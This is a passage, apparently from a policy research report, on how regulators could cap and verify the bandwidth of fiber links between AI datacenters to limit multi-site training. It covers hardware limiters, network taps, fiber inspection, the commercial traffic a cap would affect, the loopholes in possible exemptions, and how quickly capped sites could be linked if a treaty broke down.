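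A better option is to set separate limits by destination. Customers' requests do not have to pass through another large campus, so a regulator could allow 300 Gbit/s toward customers and far less between campuses. To enforce this, a verifier would have to know where the data goes. Cankaya and colleagues describe a single backbone router that handles all traffic leaving a site, both to the company's other facilities and to the internet. Measuring only the total there would mix the two. The limit between campuses would also have to allow for backups, replication, new models and any commercial service that passes work between campuses.

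Placing the limit around each node or pod preserves the large difference seen in the experiment, but would also rule out large runs on a single campus.

### Hardware limiters, taps and recomputation

Dedicated hardware could address the experiment's main weakness, which is its reliance on software that the developer controls. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering firm Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits bandwidth at each tray, a single unit of computing equipment in a rack. The prototype uses data processing units, which are programmable network processors that work separately from a server's main processor. The verifier would still have to make sure that the developer had not reprogrammed or bypassed the device.

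Such a limiter reveals very little about the developer's business, because the verifier can see how much data passes and how fast, but not the encrypted content. For the same reason, the verifier cannot tell whether data below the limit is text, a backup or a compressed update, or which model the chips are running.

Network taps can answer those questions. A tap copies the data on a cable without disrupting it, in the simplest case by diverting 5% to 10% of the light in a fiber. Cankaya and colleagues propose a system that works as follows:

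1. The verifier places taps on every cable that leaves the site.
2. A processor behind each tap computes a hash of the data. A hash is a short code that serves as a fingerprint: the same data always gives the same code, and finding different data with that code is practically impossible.
3. The verifier receives only the hashes and records when they arrive. The developer keeps the original data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to submit the matching data to a secure facility that both sides have agreed on.
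5. The facility reruns the declared work on the recorded inputs and checks that it produces the recorded outputs. This is called recomputation. The facility then reports whether the work followed the rules, without showing the verifier the data itself.

The developer can use its own splitter to watch the cable that carries the hashes and make sure that nothing else leaks to the verifier, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the complete design on hardware, and it works only if the site has no unmonitored connection to the outside.

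Random checks work here much as they do with chip serial numbers. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Training across sites would normally leave far more false records than that. If a tenth of the records on a link held gradients that the developer had declared as backups, 50 checks would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one.

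A verifier may not need full recomputation to find out what kind of data a link carries. The hash commits the developer to the exact data, so the facility can decrypt a sample and see whether it contains text, files or gradients. Recomputation adds protection against a developer who tries to disguise training traffic as something harmless.

It is also the hardest part of the system, because the facility has to reproduce the original results almost exactly. Cankaya and colleagues point out that common inference software already gives identical results on the same hardware with the same settings, and that DeepSeek has released code designed to do so in a frontier model. Training is harder to reproduce because every step depends on the ones before it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* (Cankaya, 2026), which proposes a complete verification system, recommends starting with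 inference. Inspectors would audit finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

Lucid Computing argues for limits over taps in the near term. A limiter uses mature equipment, does not give a verifier's facility access to model weights or customers' data, and does not require anyone to set aside GPUs for recomputation. The company accepts that taps with recomputation could give stronger guarantees, especially against the training of models no larger than today's.

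Taps themselves appear affordable. Cankaya estimates that equipment to record 60 Tbit/s at the edge of a 200,000-GPU datacenter would cost about $885,000, roughly 0.01% of the datacenter's cost. This capacity would be enough for the 13 Tbit/s in the five-site example but not for the 236 Tbit/s that a model with DeepSeek-V3's share of inactive parameters would need.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests at the speed of a single 400 Gbit/s link. A server with 32 processor cores could keep up with large packets of 4,096 bytes, but fell behind with the smallest packets, which can arrive at 595 million per second on such a link. A data processing unit was too slow, reaching only about 162 Gbit/s with its built-in accelerator. A verifier would need about 340 of these 400 Gbit/s systems to record one direction of WhiteFiber's 136 Tbit/s link. Amodo Design expects that specialized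 programmable chips could do the same work in less space, but has not yet tested them.

Storing the original data is a bigger obstacle than hashing it. At 13 Tbit/s, a campus sends about 140,000 terabytes a day. The developer could keep only the hashes and recreate the gradients when challenged, but the recreated gradients would have to match the originals to the last bit. With low-communication training at 16 Gbit/s, the total is 173 terabytes a day, or about 16,000 over a 90-day run, which a large developer could store. Such training is therefore harder to detect by traffic volume, but its traffic is easier to record in full.

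Training across datacenters is still a difficult case for taps. When a reader asked whether the proposed system would have to forbid it, Cankaya called it a "tricky edge case" because the links carry so much data and are hard to secure. A verifier could sample fibers at random instead of recording them all. Cankaya also expects future clusters to be so large that developers will not need to pre-train across several sites. A per-site cap would rule out those clusters, so training across sites would become the normal way to do a large run.

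The same reader suggested matching hashes of the data leaving one monitored campus with hashes of the data arriving at another. If they matched, the verifier would know that the data had gone to a declared site and not to hidden chips. This would suit a rule that permits training across campuses but limits the total computation. Under a rule that forbids such training, the verifier would still have to examine the contents of the matched data.

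## Whether inspectors can find and measure the fiber links between sites

Taps and limiters work only on cables that a verifier knows about. If a developer connects two campuses with one undeclared fiber, it can train over that fiber while the declared links carry only customers' requests and backups. To enforce a link cap, a verifier therefore has to find every fiber that enters a declared site, measure the capacity of the equipment on it, and confirm the data rate. This is harder than one would expect from the volume of traffic, because the equipment is small.

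### The parts of a link and what they can carry

A high-capacity link begins and ends at a router, which directs data to and from the machines at its site. A transceiver, a small module that plugs into the router, turns the data into light of one color, or wavelength. A multiplexer combines dozens of wavelengths on one strand of glass, and similar equipment at the far end separates them. A second strand usually carries traffic the other way, so engineers count fiber in pairs. On long routes, amplifiers strengthen the light as it fades. Meta's *ILA Evo* (2025) puts the usual distance between amplifier sites at 80 to 100 kilometers.

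New links between AI sites commonly carry 800 Gbit/s on each wavelength, but even fiber already in the ground can carry more. AT&T sent 1.6 Tbit/s on one wavelength over 296 km between Newark and Philadelphia, according to Converge Digest's *AT&T Tests 1.6Tbps Wavelength Over 296km*. The rate is somewhat lower over longer distances. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Lumen and Ciena Transmit 1.2 Tbps Wavelength Service Across 3,050 Kilometers* (2025) describes a trial on a carrier's working network that sent 1.2 Tbit/s on one wavelength over 3,050 km.

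Meta puts 64 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s on each fiber pair, or 51.2 Tbit/s in each direction. Nokia says its equipment carries 50 to 75 Tbit/s. Optical Connections (2026) reports 76.8 Tbit/s with faster transmitters, which take up more space and use more power.

The table uses Meta's figures to calculate what a link needs at different rates.

| Rate each way | Example | Wavelengths | Fiber pairs | Transceivers at both ends |
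|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | Threshold in MIRI's draft treaty | 1, mostly idle | 1 | 2 |
| 1 Tbit/s | Roughly what DeepSeek-V3 needs for ordinary training on two sites | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 Tbit/s | – | 13 | 1 | 26 |
| 100 Tbit/s | – | 125 | 2 | 250 |
| 6,000 Tbit/s | Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design | 7,500 | 118 | 15,000 |

Two pairs of strands can carry 100 Tbit/s, and the cables on long routes often contain 864 strands, according to the Fiber Broadband Association's *Fiber for Breakfast Week 7* (2026). The equipment at each end also takes little space and power. Meta can connect four fiber pairs per rack, so a 100 Tbit/s link would take up about half a rack. Meta's transceivers add 10 to 15 watts each, so the 125 in that half rack would use less than two kilowatts on a campus that might use 100 megawatts.

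### How Meta builds and expands its links

Meta has connected its datacenters with a dedicated network, the Express Backbone, since about 2015. Running long fiber routes to each new datacenter was slow, so Meta began to prepare metropolitan areas in advance. It builds two rings of fiber around an area and connects the long-distance routes to them. A new datacenter then only needs a connection to the rings.

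Much of the later expansion happens inside buildings. Meta can double capacity by replacing 400 Gbit/s equipment with 800 Gbit/s equipment, or by adding a second set of routers in parallel. It also used to turn data into light with separate boxes that drew up to two kilowatts each. The plug-in transceivers that replaced them cut power use by 80% to 90%. An outside observer would see little sign of these changes.

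Links for AI training are recent. Meta wanted larger GPU clusters than its campuses could hold, so it looked for more sites nearby, and then farther away, until it had enough power for a region. The equipment depends on the distance. Up to 10 kilometers, Meta uses simple transceivers that each need their own fiber pair. Beyond that, it sends 64 wavelengths over each pair. Its first AI links were short enough not to need amplifier sites along the route, which Meta needs only beyond 150 kilometers.

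Meta reports that the link between a single pair of its AI sites has twice the capacity of the global backbone it built over ten years, although it gives no total in bits per second. Meta usually has to lay new fiber to get enough strands. That construction is conspicuous, but Meta needs it because it wants so much bandwidth. The five-site run in the earlier example needs about 13 Tbit/s per site for ordinary training if the model uses all its parameters for every token, and one existing pair of strands at each site could carry that.

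### Finding every fiber

The table rates six methods a verifier could use. The ratings are judgments, because no one has tested any of these methods as a check on the links of a real AI site.

| Method | Finding every fiber | Measuring installed capacity | Confirming the rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permits | New trenches and amplifier sites only | Weak | No use |
| Carrier records | Strong for leased fiber, if carriers must report | Good for leased wavelengths, weak for dark fiber | Possible for leased wavelengths |
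| Purchases of optical equipment | No use | Useful for very large links | No use |
| Inspection of cable entrances | Strong at a declared site | Good, if inspectors may open the equipment | No use |
| Optical testing | Shows where a known strand leads | Counts the wavelengths in use | Weak |
| Sealed or jointly controlled limiters | No use | Sets a ceiling | Strong on known fibers |

Public records show where many long fiber routes run. *InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015) mapped the long-haul fiber network of the United States from carriers' maps, right-of-way filings, environmental impact statements and lease agreements. It located 542 conduits, the buried tubes or trenches that hold cables, and found that most followed roads or railways.

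The map is incomplete, as its makers acknowledge. It largely leaves out fiber within metropolitan areas, which a developer would use to link campuses 20 kilometers apart. Some long routes are also poorly documented. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) used the same data and found that links with unknown paths were only 6% of the total but made up a third of the network's length. Inspectors also can't tell from a conduit's position how many strands it contains or which of them carry data.

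Amplifier sites are easier to spot than buried cable. They are typically small, fenced buildings with backup generators, often in remote places. The Fiber Broadband Association describes sites with 17 to 200 racks. At Meta's usual spacing, a 1,100-kilometer link, about the distance between Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses, would need 10 to 13 amplifier sites. But a developer can rent space in existing sites, and some links are short enough to need none, such as WhiteFiber's 83-kilometer link under Meta's 150-kilometer rule.

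New equipment also reduces the number of buildings needed. Fierce Network's *Ciena makes the case for hyper-rail photonics in data center fiber networks* reports that one customer of the equipment maker Ciena would have needed 22 amplifier huts with older technology. Ciena's new system amplifies 128 fiber pairs in one rack. At 51.2 Tbit/s per pair, that rack could handle about 6,500 Tbit/s, slightly more than Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design requires.

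Hollow-core fiber, in which light travels through air instead of glass, may further reduce the number of amplifier sites. *When Less is More* (Tornatore, 2026) gives losses of 0.05 to 0.1 decibels per kilometer, compared with about 0.2 for ordinary fiber. If each amplifier made up for the same loss as before, amplifiers could stand two to four times as far apart. Hollow-core fiber also makes it practical to send traffic both ways on one strand, which would halve the number of strands to find. *China's hollow-core fiber trial pushes 51.3 Tb/s over 128 miles* (Uko, 2026) describes a trial that covered this distance (206 kilometers) without regenerating the signal, though it may still have used amplifiers along the way.

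At a declared campus, the most direct method is to inspect the cable entrances. Inspectors would compare the building plans with the ducts, open each entrance, and follow every strand to the equipment or panel where it ends. They could then seal the unused strands. Nuclear inspectors already use numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) cite this precedent in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* and list a breach of a "networking limit" among the violations to detect. But the checks they propose for datacenter inspections cover only chips, activity logs and computing power, not cables.

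A hidden fiber is the hardest case. Cankaya and colleagues mention radio signals, power lines and even heat as possible secret paths from a site, but they do not address the physical monitoring that would rule such paths out. Those channels are usually far too slow to carry a large model's updates, whereas one hidden pair of fiber strands could carry 51.2 Tbit/s. Nobody has measured how often inspectors would find a fiber that a campus owner had concealed, for example in a duct for power cables.

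Finding a cable does not reveal which site is at the other end, either. In Meta's design, a cable from a datacenter leads to a metropolitan ring, where it can join routes to many places. A verifier who wanted to limit traffic between particular pairs of campuses would have to inspect these junctions as well. Limiting all traffic leaving a site avoids this, but it also restricts traffic to customers.

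### Measuring installed capacity

Once inspectors have found a strand, they can work out its installed capacity from the transceivers at its end. For example, 13 transceivers of 800 Gbit/s on one fiber pair give it a capacity of 10.4 Tbit/s. The developer would have to let inspectors open the equipment and confirm each model, because a label may not match what is inside.

Optical testing can partly check this count. A reflectometer sends a pulse of light down a strand and times the reflections to find the strand's length and the positions of joints and breaks. Inspectors can then distinguish a strand that ends in the next building from one that runs for 80 kilometers. The test generally does not work past an amplifier, so inspectors would have to repeat it at each amplifier site on a long route. A channel monitor measures the light at each wavelength and shows how many wavelengths are active.

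Network operators already use reflectometers and channel monitors, and Converge Digest's *Coherent Advances Multi-Rail Optical Transport Platform* describes amplifier cards with both built in. A verifier would still need its own instruments or some way to trust the owner's readings. Counting wavelengths also leaves the data rate uncertain, since one wavelength may carry 400 Gbit/s or, as in AT&T's trial, 1.6 Tbit/s.

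Purchase records are most useful for very large links. Ciena, Cisco and Nokia account for 90% of optical transport equipment sales to cloud providers, according to Fierce Network, so a government could learn a lot from their customer records. Those records would not cover sales by Chinese suppliers, and Uko notes that China's progress in hollow-core fiber is largely outside the Western supply chain.

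Smaller purchases of transceivers are too small a share of the market to stand out. Cignal AI's *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed 1B Revenue in 2026* (2025) forecast more than 200,000 long-distance 800 Gbit/s transceivers for 2026, and the firm's notes from late 2026 describe volumes rising toward millions. The 250 transceivers for a 100 Tbit/s link would be about 0.1% of the forecast. A 25 Gbit/s link needs only two, and one manufacturer, Acacia, has shipped 750,000 ports of 400 Gbit/s.

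A link's installed capacity can be far below what it could carry, because the cable may contain unused strands, known as dark fiber. Burying a cable costs far more than the fiber inside it, so companies have good reason to install spare strands. Suppose a developer uses one pair in a cable of 864 strands. The installed capacity is 51.2 Tbit/s, but with equipment on all 432 pairs the cable could carry about 22,000 Tbit/s. Some of the spare fiber might legitimately serve as backup. Meta's AI links, for example, can switch to another path if one fails.

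A regulator could count the possible capacity of every strand, but then almost any cable would exceed any useful cap. Counting only strands with equipment on them, and sealing or cutting the others, would be more practical. Seals would reveal a violation only when inspectors next checked them, unless cameras monitored the panels between inspections. A developer could also break the seals openly after withdrawing from an agreement.

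### Who is responsible for a shared route

Durairajan and colleagues found that about 90% of the conduits on their map held fiber from at least two of the 20 network companies they studied, and that 12 conduits held fiber from more than 17. An inspector who opened a conduit or an amplifier site to check one developer would probably see other companies' equipment too.

A carrier's knowledge of a link depends on the type of lease. If a developer leases dark fiber, the carrier knows where the strands run but not how much data the developer sends through its own equipment. If the developer leases a wavelength, the carrier supplies the optical equipment and knows the contracted capacity and the two end points. A cap would therefore have to require developers and carriers to report every lease independently, so that the verifier could look for mismatches.

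Even this might miss a link supplied by several companies. One carrier could supply the route from the first campus to an exchange building, and another the route from there to the second campus. Neither carrier would know that the two routes formed one link. The cap would have to make the developer responsible for the whole connection, whoever owned its parts.

### Confirming the rate in use

A 10 Tbit/s link may carry very little data most of the time, and permits, purchase records and cable inspections cannot show how much it carries. Readings from the developer's routers can, but the developer controls them. Traffic analysis is also difficult because low-communication training can resemble backups.

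The simplest physical control is a slow transceiver. A module built for 25 Gbit/s cannot send 800 Gbit/s, so an inspector could install approved modules, seal them in place, and seal all remaining fiber strands. The verifier would have to make sure nobody had altered the modules before delivery. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the same concern about the slow cables in its design for limiting bandwidth inside datacenters, and recommends monitoring their supply chain. Scher and Thiergart consider that design highly feasible within two years, although it would probably require new hardware.

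If neither side trusted the other's device, each could add its own limiter to the cable, as Lucid Computing suggests, or monitor the other's device through optical splitters, as in the tapping system of Cankaya and colleagues. Their software simulation ran at about 39 Mbit/s, roughly 1/640 of 25 Gbit/s. They note that companies already process traffic at much higher speeds with similar components, but they want specialists to try to defeat the design.

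### Why a low cap is harder to check

A developer leaves more evidence when it breaks a high cap than a low one. If a regulator allows 50 Tbit/s per site and the developer wants 500, it needs about ten fiber pairs and 625 transceivers at each site. It may also have to lay cable, and on a long route it needs amplifiers for every pair at every amplifier site. Permits, suppliers' records and a visit to the router room could each expose part of this, and the regulator can tolerate missing a few transceivers.

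If each site were capped at 25 Gbit/s, a single transceiver could be evidence of a violation. Cankaya and colleagues describe 100 Gbit/s as a typical speed for a link at a datacenter's edge, so one ordinary connection to customers would have four times the capacity that the cap allows. If the cap applied only to traffic between campuses, inspectors could not tell from the hardware whether the developer was breaking it. They would need to know where the data on every port was going, and how fast, at all times.

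Bandwidth caps low enough to restrict training are mostly in the part of this range that is hard for inspectors to check. In the five-site example, linking the sites for ordinary training stops being worthwhile below about 2.6 Tbit/s per site, which four transceivers can carry. If the model had the same share of inactive parameters as DeepSeek-V3, that threshold would be about 47 Tbit/s, which still fits on one fiber pair. To hinder low-communication training, the cap would have to be far lower, and inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on sealed limiters, which no one has yet tried at an AI site.

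## Commercial uses of datacenter links that a cap would constrain

A sealed limiter on a fiber slows a customer's backup as much as it slows a training run. Several companies with large AI campuses also run search engines, social networks or clouds, which move large amounts of data between datacenters. The disruption from a link cap therefore depends on which services share the capped links and how much delay they can tolerate.

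### What companies send between datacenters

Google copies data among its datacenters with an internal service called Effingo. *Effingo* (Nawrot and Morton, 2023) explains that distant copies protect against failed drives and natural disasters, and that nearby copies let Google answer users faster. Google also moves data from full storage clusters to emptier ones. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Effingo* lists search indexes, ranking signals and perhaps users' photos among the data copied.

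GIXtools' *Google's scientists lift lid on Effingo at Sigcomm 2024* (2024) puts the volume of data Effingo copies at 1.2 exabytes (1.2 million terabytes) a day, an average of about 110 Tbit/s. With a limit of 25 Gbit/s per site, Google would need more than 4,000 sites to send that much. This probably overstates the burden, because some copies may travel between clusters on the same campus, where a link cap would not apply.

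Much of this data can be sent later, but a large share of traffic at other companies is sensitive to delay. In *Large-Scale Measurements and Prediction of DC-WAN Traffic*, Wang, Li and colleagues studied Baidu, a Chinese search and cloud company that runs over 1,000 services in tens of datacenters. About 38% of the traffic between datacenters came from delay-sensitive services such as web search, and the rest was mostly bulk transfers and batch computing with looser deadlines. Earlier studies had found 5% to 20% for the delay-sensitive share.

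The table gives a typical volume for each kind of service. The database and video figures are illustrative, and the figure for user requests is Cankaya's estimate for streamed text.

| Service | Typical volume | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Database replication | 8 Gbit/s for a database that changes by one gigabyte per second | Sustained bandwidth, and low delay if a second site must confirm each change |
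| Storage replication | 110 Tbit/s across all of Google | Sustained bandwidth, though most copies can wait |
| Backup and disaster recovery | One petabyte (1,000 terabytes) for a large archive | Long bursts, most urgently when a company restores lost data |
| User requests and answers | 300 Gbit/s for 100,000 GPUs | Low delay |
| Video and other content | 500 Gbit/s for 100,000 viewers at 5 Mbit/s each | Bursts between datacenters, then a steady flow to viewers |
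| New model weights | 1.3 terabytes per copy | Short bursts |
| Ordinary cloud traffic | Links of several Tbit/s at Baidu | A mixture of all three |

A bandwidth cap would delay urgent data only by making it queue, since it would not lengthen the route a signal takes. Network operators already reserve capacity for urgent data, so bulk copying would slow down first. But if a cap left Baidu with less than 38% of the bandwidth it uses, its users would face delays even if urgent data were perfectly prioritized.

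The effect of a cap also depends on its form. At Baidu, a quarter of the datacenter pairs carried 99% of the urgent traffic, and the other pairs averaged less than 100 Mbit/s. A limit of 25 Gbit/s per pair would therefore constrain urgent traffic almost exclusively on the busiest routes.

### How long a copy takes

AI companies move model weights often. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* gives several occasions, including starting a model on new machines, adding copies to meet demand and replacing an old version. Take a set of weights of 1.3 terabytes, about the size of DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits per parameter. It contains 10.4 terabits, so at 25 Gbit/s a copy takes

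10.4 terabits ÷ 25 Gbit/s = 416 seconds, or about 7 minutes.

The table compares this with a smaller and a larger transfer.

| Transfer | At 1 Tbit/s | At 25 Gbit/s | At 8 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to 2% of the weights (26 gigabytes) | 0.2 seconds | 8 seconds | 7 hours |
| Full set of weights (1.3 terabytes) | 10 seconds | 7 minutes | 15 days |
| Archive of one petabyte | 2.2 hours | 3.7 days | 32 years |

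For a company that releases a model every few months, a seven-minute transfer is a minor nuisance, but a fifteen-day transfer is a serious delay, especially if the company needs to replace a faulty model everywhere. Sending 1.3 terabytes at 8 Mbit/s takes about fifteen days, so the company would do better to send a drive by courier. If the drive arrives the next day, the average data rate is 120 Mbit/s.

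A developer could also ship training updates between sites on drives. If DeepSeek-V3 were trained on two sites of 2,048 chips, one exchange a day would mean 8,640 steps between exchanges. The training would probably suffer, but a regulator who set such a low cap would still have to monitor shipments of drives.

Reinforcement learning requires copying weights much more often. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system ByteDance uses to send new weights to the GPUs that generate attempts at problems. Some of these GPUs are in other datacenters. Each training step produces a new version of the weights, typically every few minutes to tens of minutes, so a seven-minute transfer could take up most of the interval.

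Developers can shorten the transfer by sending only what has changed. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, found that a step of reinforcement learning altered only 1% to 3% of the parameters in the models they examined, because the steps are very small and rounding to 16 bits hides the smallest changes. Their system cut the data sent per step 79-fold for an 8-billion-parameter model without losing any information. In an example from Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, a full set of weights takes up 1,024 gibibytes and the average update takes up 20.3, or about 2%.

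This makes a cap of 25 Gbit/s less restrictive for businesses, and less of an obstacle to reinforcement learning across sites. The effect is smaller for a newly pre-trained model, because pre-training changes far more of the parameters.

### How much of the demand comes from AI training

According to Koley and Singh, Google's wide-area traffic grew tenfold from 2020 to 2025, which is about 58% a year. They do not break the total down by service, and AI is unlikely to explain all of the growth. *On Efficient Data Transfers Across Geographically Dispersed Datacenters* (2019) shows that traffic among Facebook's datacenters was growing much faster than traffic to its users years before chatbots became popular.

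Fiber sales are more direct evidence of demand from AI. Zayo's *Organizations That Treat Networks as an AI Afterthought Will Struggle*, a press release for the company's 2026 report, covers purchases by nearly 6,000 customers. Demand for long-haul dark fiber doubled between 2024 and 2025, and large cloud companies and telecom carriers made 95% of the long-haul purchases. In some cities with many AI projects, demand for local dark fiber rose as much as 20-fold. Zayo attributes the long-haul growth to links between AI datacenters and the local growth to inference, which companies want to run close to their users.

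Zayo sells fiber and benefits if customers believe they need more of it. Its figures also measure purchases, which customers may make years before they use the capacity. Financial institutions bought 2.3 times as much wavelength capacity as before, and few of them train large models, so AI training cannot account for all the growth.

The research firm TeleGeography does not try to separate AI traffic from other traffic. Mauldin (2026), in *Connecting the AI Revolution*, calls the separation impossible for international traffic. Content, cloud and AI companies used 75% of international capacity in 2025, but that figure includes video and social media. Mauldin also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are building private networks between their datacenters. A cap on all traffic from a campus might burden these two companies less than Google or Microsoft, which run many other services.

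Meta is the clearest example of a company that separates training across campuses from other AI traffic. In @Scale's *AI Impact on Backbone*, a summary of a conference talk, Meta says it first expected AI traffic to stay mostly inside datacenters. Instead, traffic on its backbone rose by 30% to 50% because AI systems needed copies of data in several places, fresh data, and inference in other regions. These uses do not require one training run to span several campuses. Meta is building separate links for runs that do, and its *10x Backbone* (2025) puts the capacity between one pair of AI sites at twice that of the entire older backbone.

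If capacity is a fair guide to demand, joining GPU clusters takes far more bandwidth than Meta's other traffic between datacenters. A regulator might therefore find a cap that prevents ordinary synchronous training but leaves room for everything else. This looks harder for Google, whose copying would average about 2.6 Tbit/s per region if spread evenly over its 43 cloud regions. The busiest regions surely need more. The average alone already matches the cap needed to stop ordinary training in the five-site example, and a cap aimed at low-communication training would constrain Google's other services much more.

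### Exemptions and the loopholes they open

Companies can reduce some of the burden of a cap themselves. Meta schedules bulk transfers and places work closer to the data it needs. Effingo, Google's data-copying system, sends one copy across an ocean and then makes further copies from that one. A regulator would still have to exempt some traffic, and a developer could use each exemption to send training data.

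| Exemption | Who benefits | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Cap only the halls that hold accelerators | Storage, databases and ordinary cloud services | Uncapped machines on the same campus relay training updates |
| Leave a separate storage network uncapped | Replication and backup | Sites exchange updates as stored files |
| Allow short bursts | Model releases and urgent recovery | Low-communication training also works in bursts |
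| Allow fast transfers in one direction | Backup and model releases | Reinforcement learning and one-way rings of sites |
| License particular links or transfers | Any service the regulator approves | False declarations and steadily larger licenses |

**Accelerator halls.** Google's network already has a suitable boundary for a cap. Koley and Singh describe one network for traffic among accelerators and another that connects them to storage and to distant sites. A regulator could cap the data leaving the accelerator hall and ignore traffic between storage machines. The cap would have to include data sent only to the building next door, since that data could otherwise be relayed from there.

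A limit of 25 Gbit/s on traffic into and out of the hall would be tolerable for text. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens take up about 30 terabytes at two bytes each, which could be transferred in under three hours. Answers to users would also fit if servers outside the hall added the formatting, though images and video would need a larger allowance. Of the five exemptions, this one affects unrelated business the least, but a limit at the hall would hinder DiLoCo no more than the same limit at the edge of the campus.

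**Storage networks.** Facebook's *Building Express Backbone* explains that bursts of photo and video copying between datacenters could disturb users' traffic, so Meta's Express Backbone carries transfers between datacenters separately. A regulator could exempt such a network from the cap.

Developers already use cloud storage to send weights between datacenters during training. When Cursor, a maker of coding software, trained a model with reinforcement learning, it uploaded the changes in the weights after every step to shared cloud storage, where clusters in the United States and Europe could download them (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). *AReaL-DTE* (2026) compares ways to send new weights, and every method that worked between clusters went through storage. Sites could also exchange DiLoCo updates by saving them as files in shared storage.

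Requiring a one-day wait before other campuses could open a new file would make it harder to train a model across sites, because the sites could exchange training updates no faster than by courier. Most backups could tolerate the delay, but databases and search indexes could not.

Scher and Thiergart's design lets each pod communicate at full speed in a burst about once every 48 hours to load models. Suppose a regulator gives a whole campus a similar allowance, enough to send one 1.3-terabyte set of weights in ten seconds. A full exchange of 4-bit updates for DeepSeek-V3 is about a quarter of that size. With one burst an hour, two sites with ten-second steps could exchange updates every 360 steps, which is within the range of DiLoCo's first experiments. One burst every 48 hours would allow an exchange only every 17,280 steps, so the regulator should worry more about how often bursts occur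 than how large they are.

**One-way transfers.** Backups and model releases could keep their speed if a regulator slowed only one direction of each link. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, based on what the chips are supposed to be doing. For example, chips used to generate long answers need very little outgoing bandwidth.

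A rule that only made each link one-way would fail once the developer had three sites, because the first could send to the second, the second to the third, and the third back to the first. Software for combining gradients often uses this kind of ring. The regulator would instead have to designate each site as a sender or a receiver. Reinforcement learning would still work, because only text has to travel back to the trainer.

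A regulator could also license exceptions, approving individual links or transfers after learning what they are for. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats computing power similarly, allowing training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations only with approval and monitoring. A license for a fast link could likewise require the developer to let a verifier sample the data to catch false declarations.

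Licenses would need frequent revision. A limit that matched Google's traffic in 2020 would have covered only a tenth of it by 2025. If the regulator raised the limit each time a company showed that its business had grown, the cap would soon leave room for training, but refusing to raise it would restrict services unrelated to training.

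## How quickly capped sites could be linked if a treaty broke down

Fiber that a regulator leaves in place for backups and customers would still be in the ground if a government abandoned the treaty. A breakout of this kind pays off only if it succeeds before others can respond. Breakout time is the time from abandoning the limit to having a useful joint training run, in which the sites train one model together faster than any of them could alone. A developer can prepare its links and its software in parallel, so

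**breakout time = link time or software time, whichever is longer**

A developer can get a faster link by raising the rate on working equipment, adding equipment to dark fiber, or laying new fiber. Raising the rate can take minutes, while laying new fiber can take two years, so a treaty's strength depends on which of these options it leaves available.

### How long each stage takes

Telecom carriers sell extra capacity on routes where the equipment is already running. Zayo's *Waves On Demand* (2023) advertises automated delivery within 24 hours, at up to 400 Gbit/s, on the company's most popular routes. ISPreview's *Zayo Expand Connectivity via New 400Gbps Waves on Demand Service* (2024) reports that a similar European service takes five working days, compared with an industry norm of 30 or more. The carrier Lumen commits to 20 days on selected routes. Zayo says its standard orders usually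 take 30 to 90 days.

These figures come from sellers and include time for paperwork. A developer that owns its equipment and has been running it slowly to comply with a cap might only have to change a setting. Zayo's customers can open a connection to Amazon's cloud at some datacenters in five minutes, which suggests how quickly a software change can be made.

How quickly a developer could add equipment to dark fiber depends mostly on whether it has the equipment in stock. EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026) reports that typical lead times have grown from about three months to 12–15 months, and that some orders take 18 months or longer. Some suppliers quote delivery dates in 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro*, a blog post on the optical equipment market. The shortage would slow a breakout today, but it may be over by the time a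 treaty fails. The IEEE ComSoc post also notes that large cloud companies can secure supplies years ahead.

WhiteFiber's 83-kilometer link is the best recent example of a real deployment. In July 2026, the company reported a test at 111 Tbit/s over dark fiber. By late September, Haim was describing a commercial deployment at 136 Tbit/s, and sales to customers began in October. Turning a working test into a product therefore took two to three months. The companies have not published when they began installing equipment, so the full commissioning time is unknown. A developer in a hurry could also start training before the link met the standard that paying customers expect.

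DC Blox, which builds datacenters and fiber routes, took about a year to build a 55-mile (89-kilometer) fiber ring around Atlanta. Data Center Frontier's *AI Puts Fiber on the Critical Path* reports that most permits arrived in the first two months, but several arrived barely in time. On other projects, the permit for a single segment has taken 12 to 18 months. Jones, in *Your AI Campus Has a Power Date. It Needs a Network Date*, says the whole process can take up to two years where no fiber exists. Jones works for a fiber company, which benefits when customers order early.

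Buyers can shorten some of these delays by paying more. Large cables take 70 to 80 weeks to arrive at the normal price of $7 to $7.50 per foot, but some are in stock for $10 to $14. At the highest price, enough cable for the Atlanta ring would cost about $2 million extra. Permits are harder for a company to speed up, but a government that has decided to break a treaty could waive its own permit requirements. The published times may therefore overestimate how long a state-backed breakout would take.

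No developer has published how long it takes to prepare software for training across several sites. OpenAI had to change its software to train GPT-4.5 on several clusters, but did not say how much time that added. Google already trains across campuses and might need almost no time. A company that has never done so might need several months, though this is a guess. Open-source versions of DiLoCo exist, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran it on two servers as part of a small research project. Making it reliable on 100,000 chips would be much harder. But a developer could do most of that work on a single campus while obeying the cap, so the software may be ready before the breakout begins.

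| Stage | Short end | Long end | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the rate on working equipment | Minutes to a day | 90 days | Whether a carrier has to take part |
| Add equipment to dark fiber | 3 months, or less from stock | 18 months or more | Supply of optical equipment |
| Lay new fiber | 1 year | 2 years | Permits and cable |
| Prepare the training software | Almost none | Several months (a guess) | Experience with multi-site runs |
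| Build a large new campus, for comparison | 4 months | 3.6 years | Power and construction |

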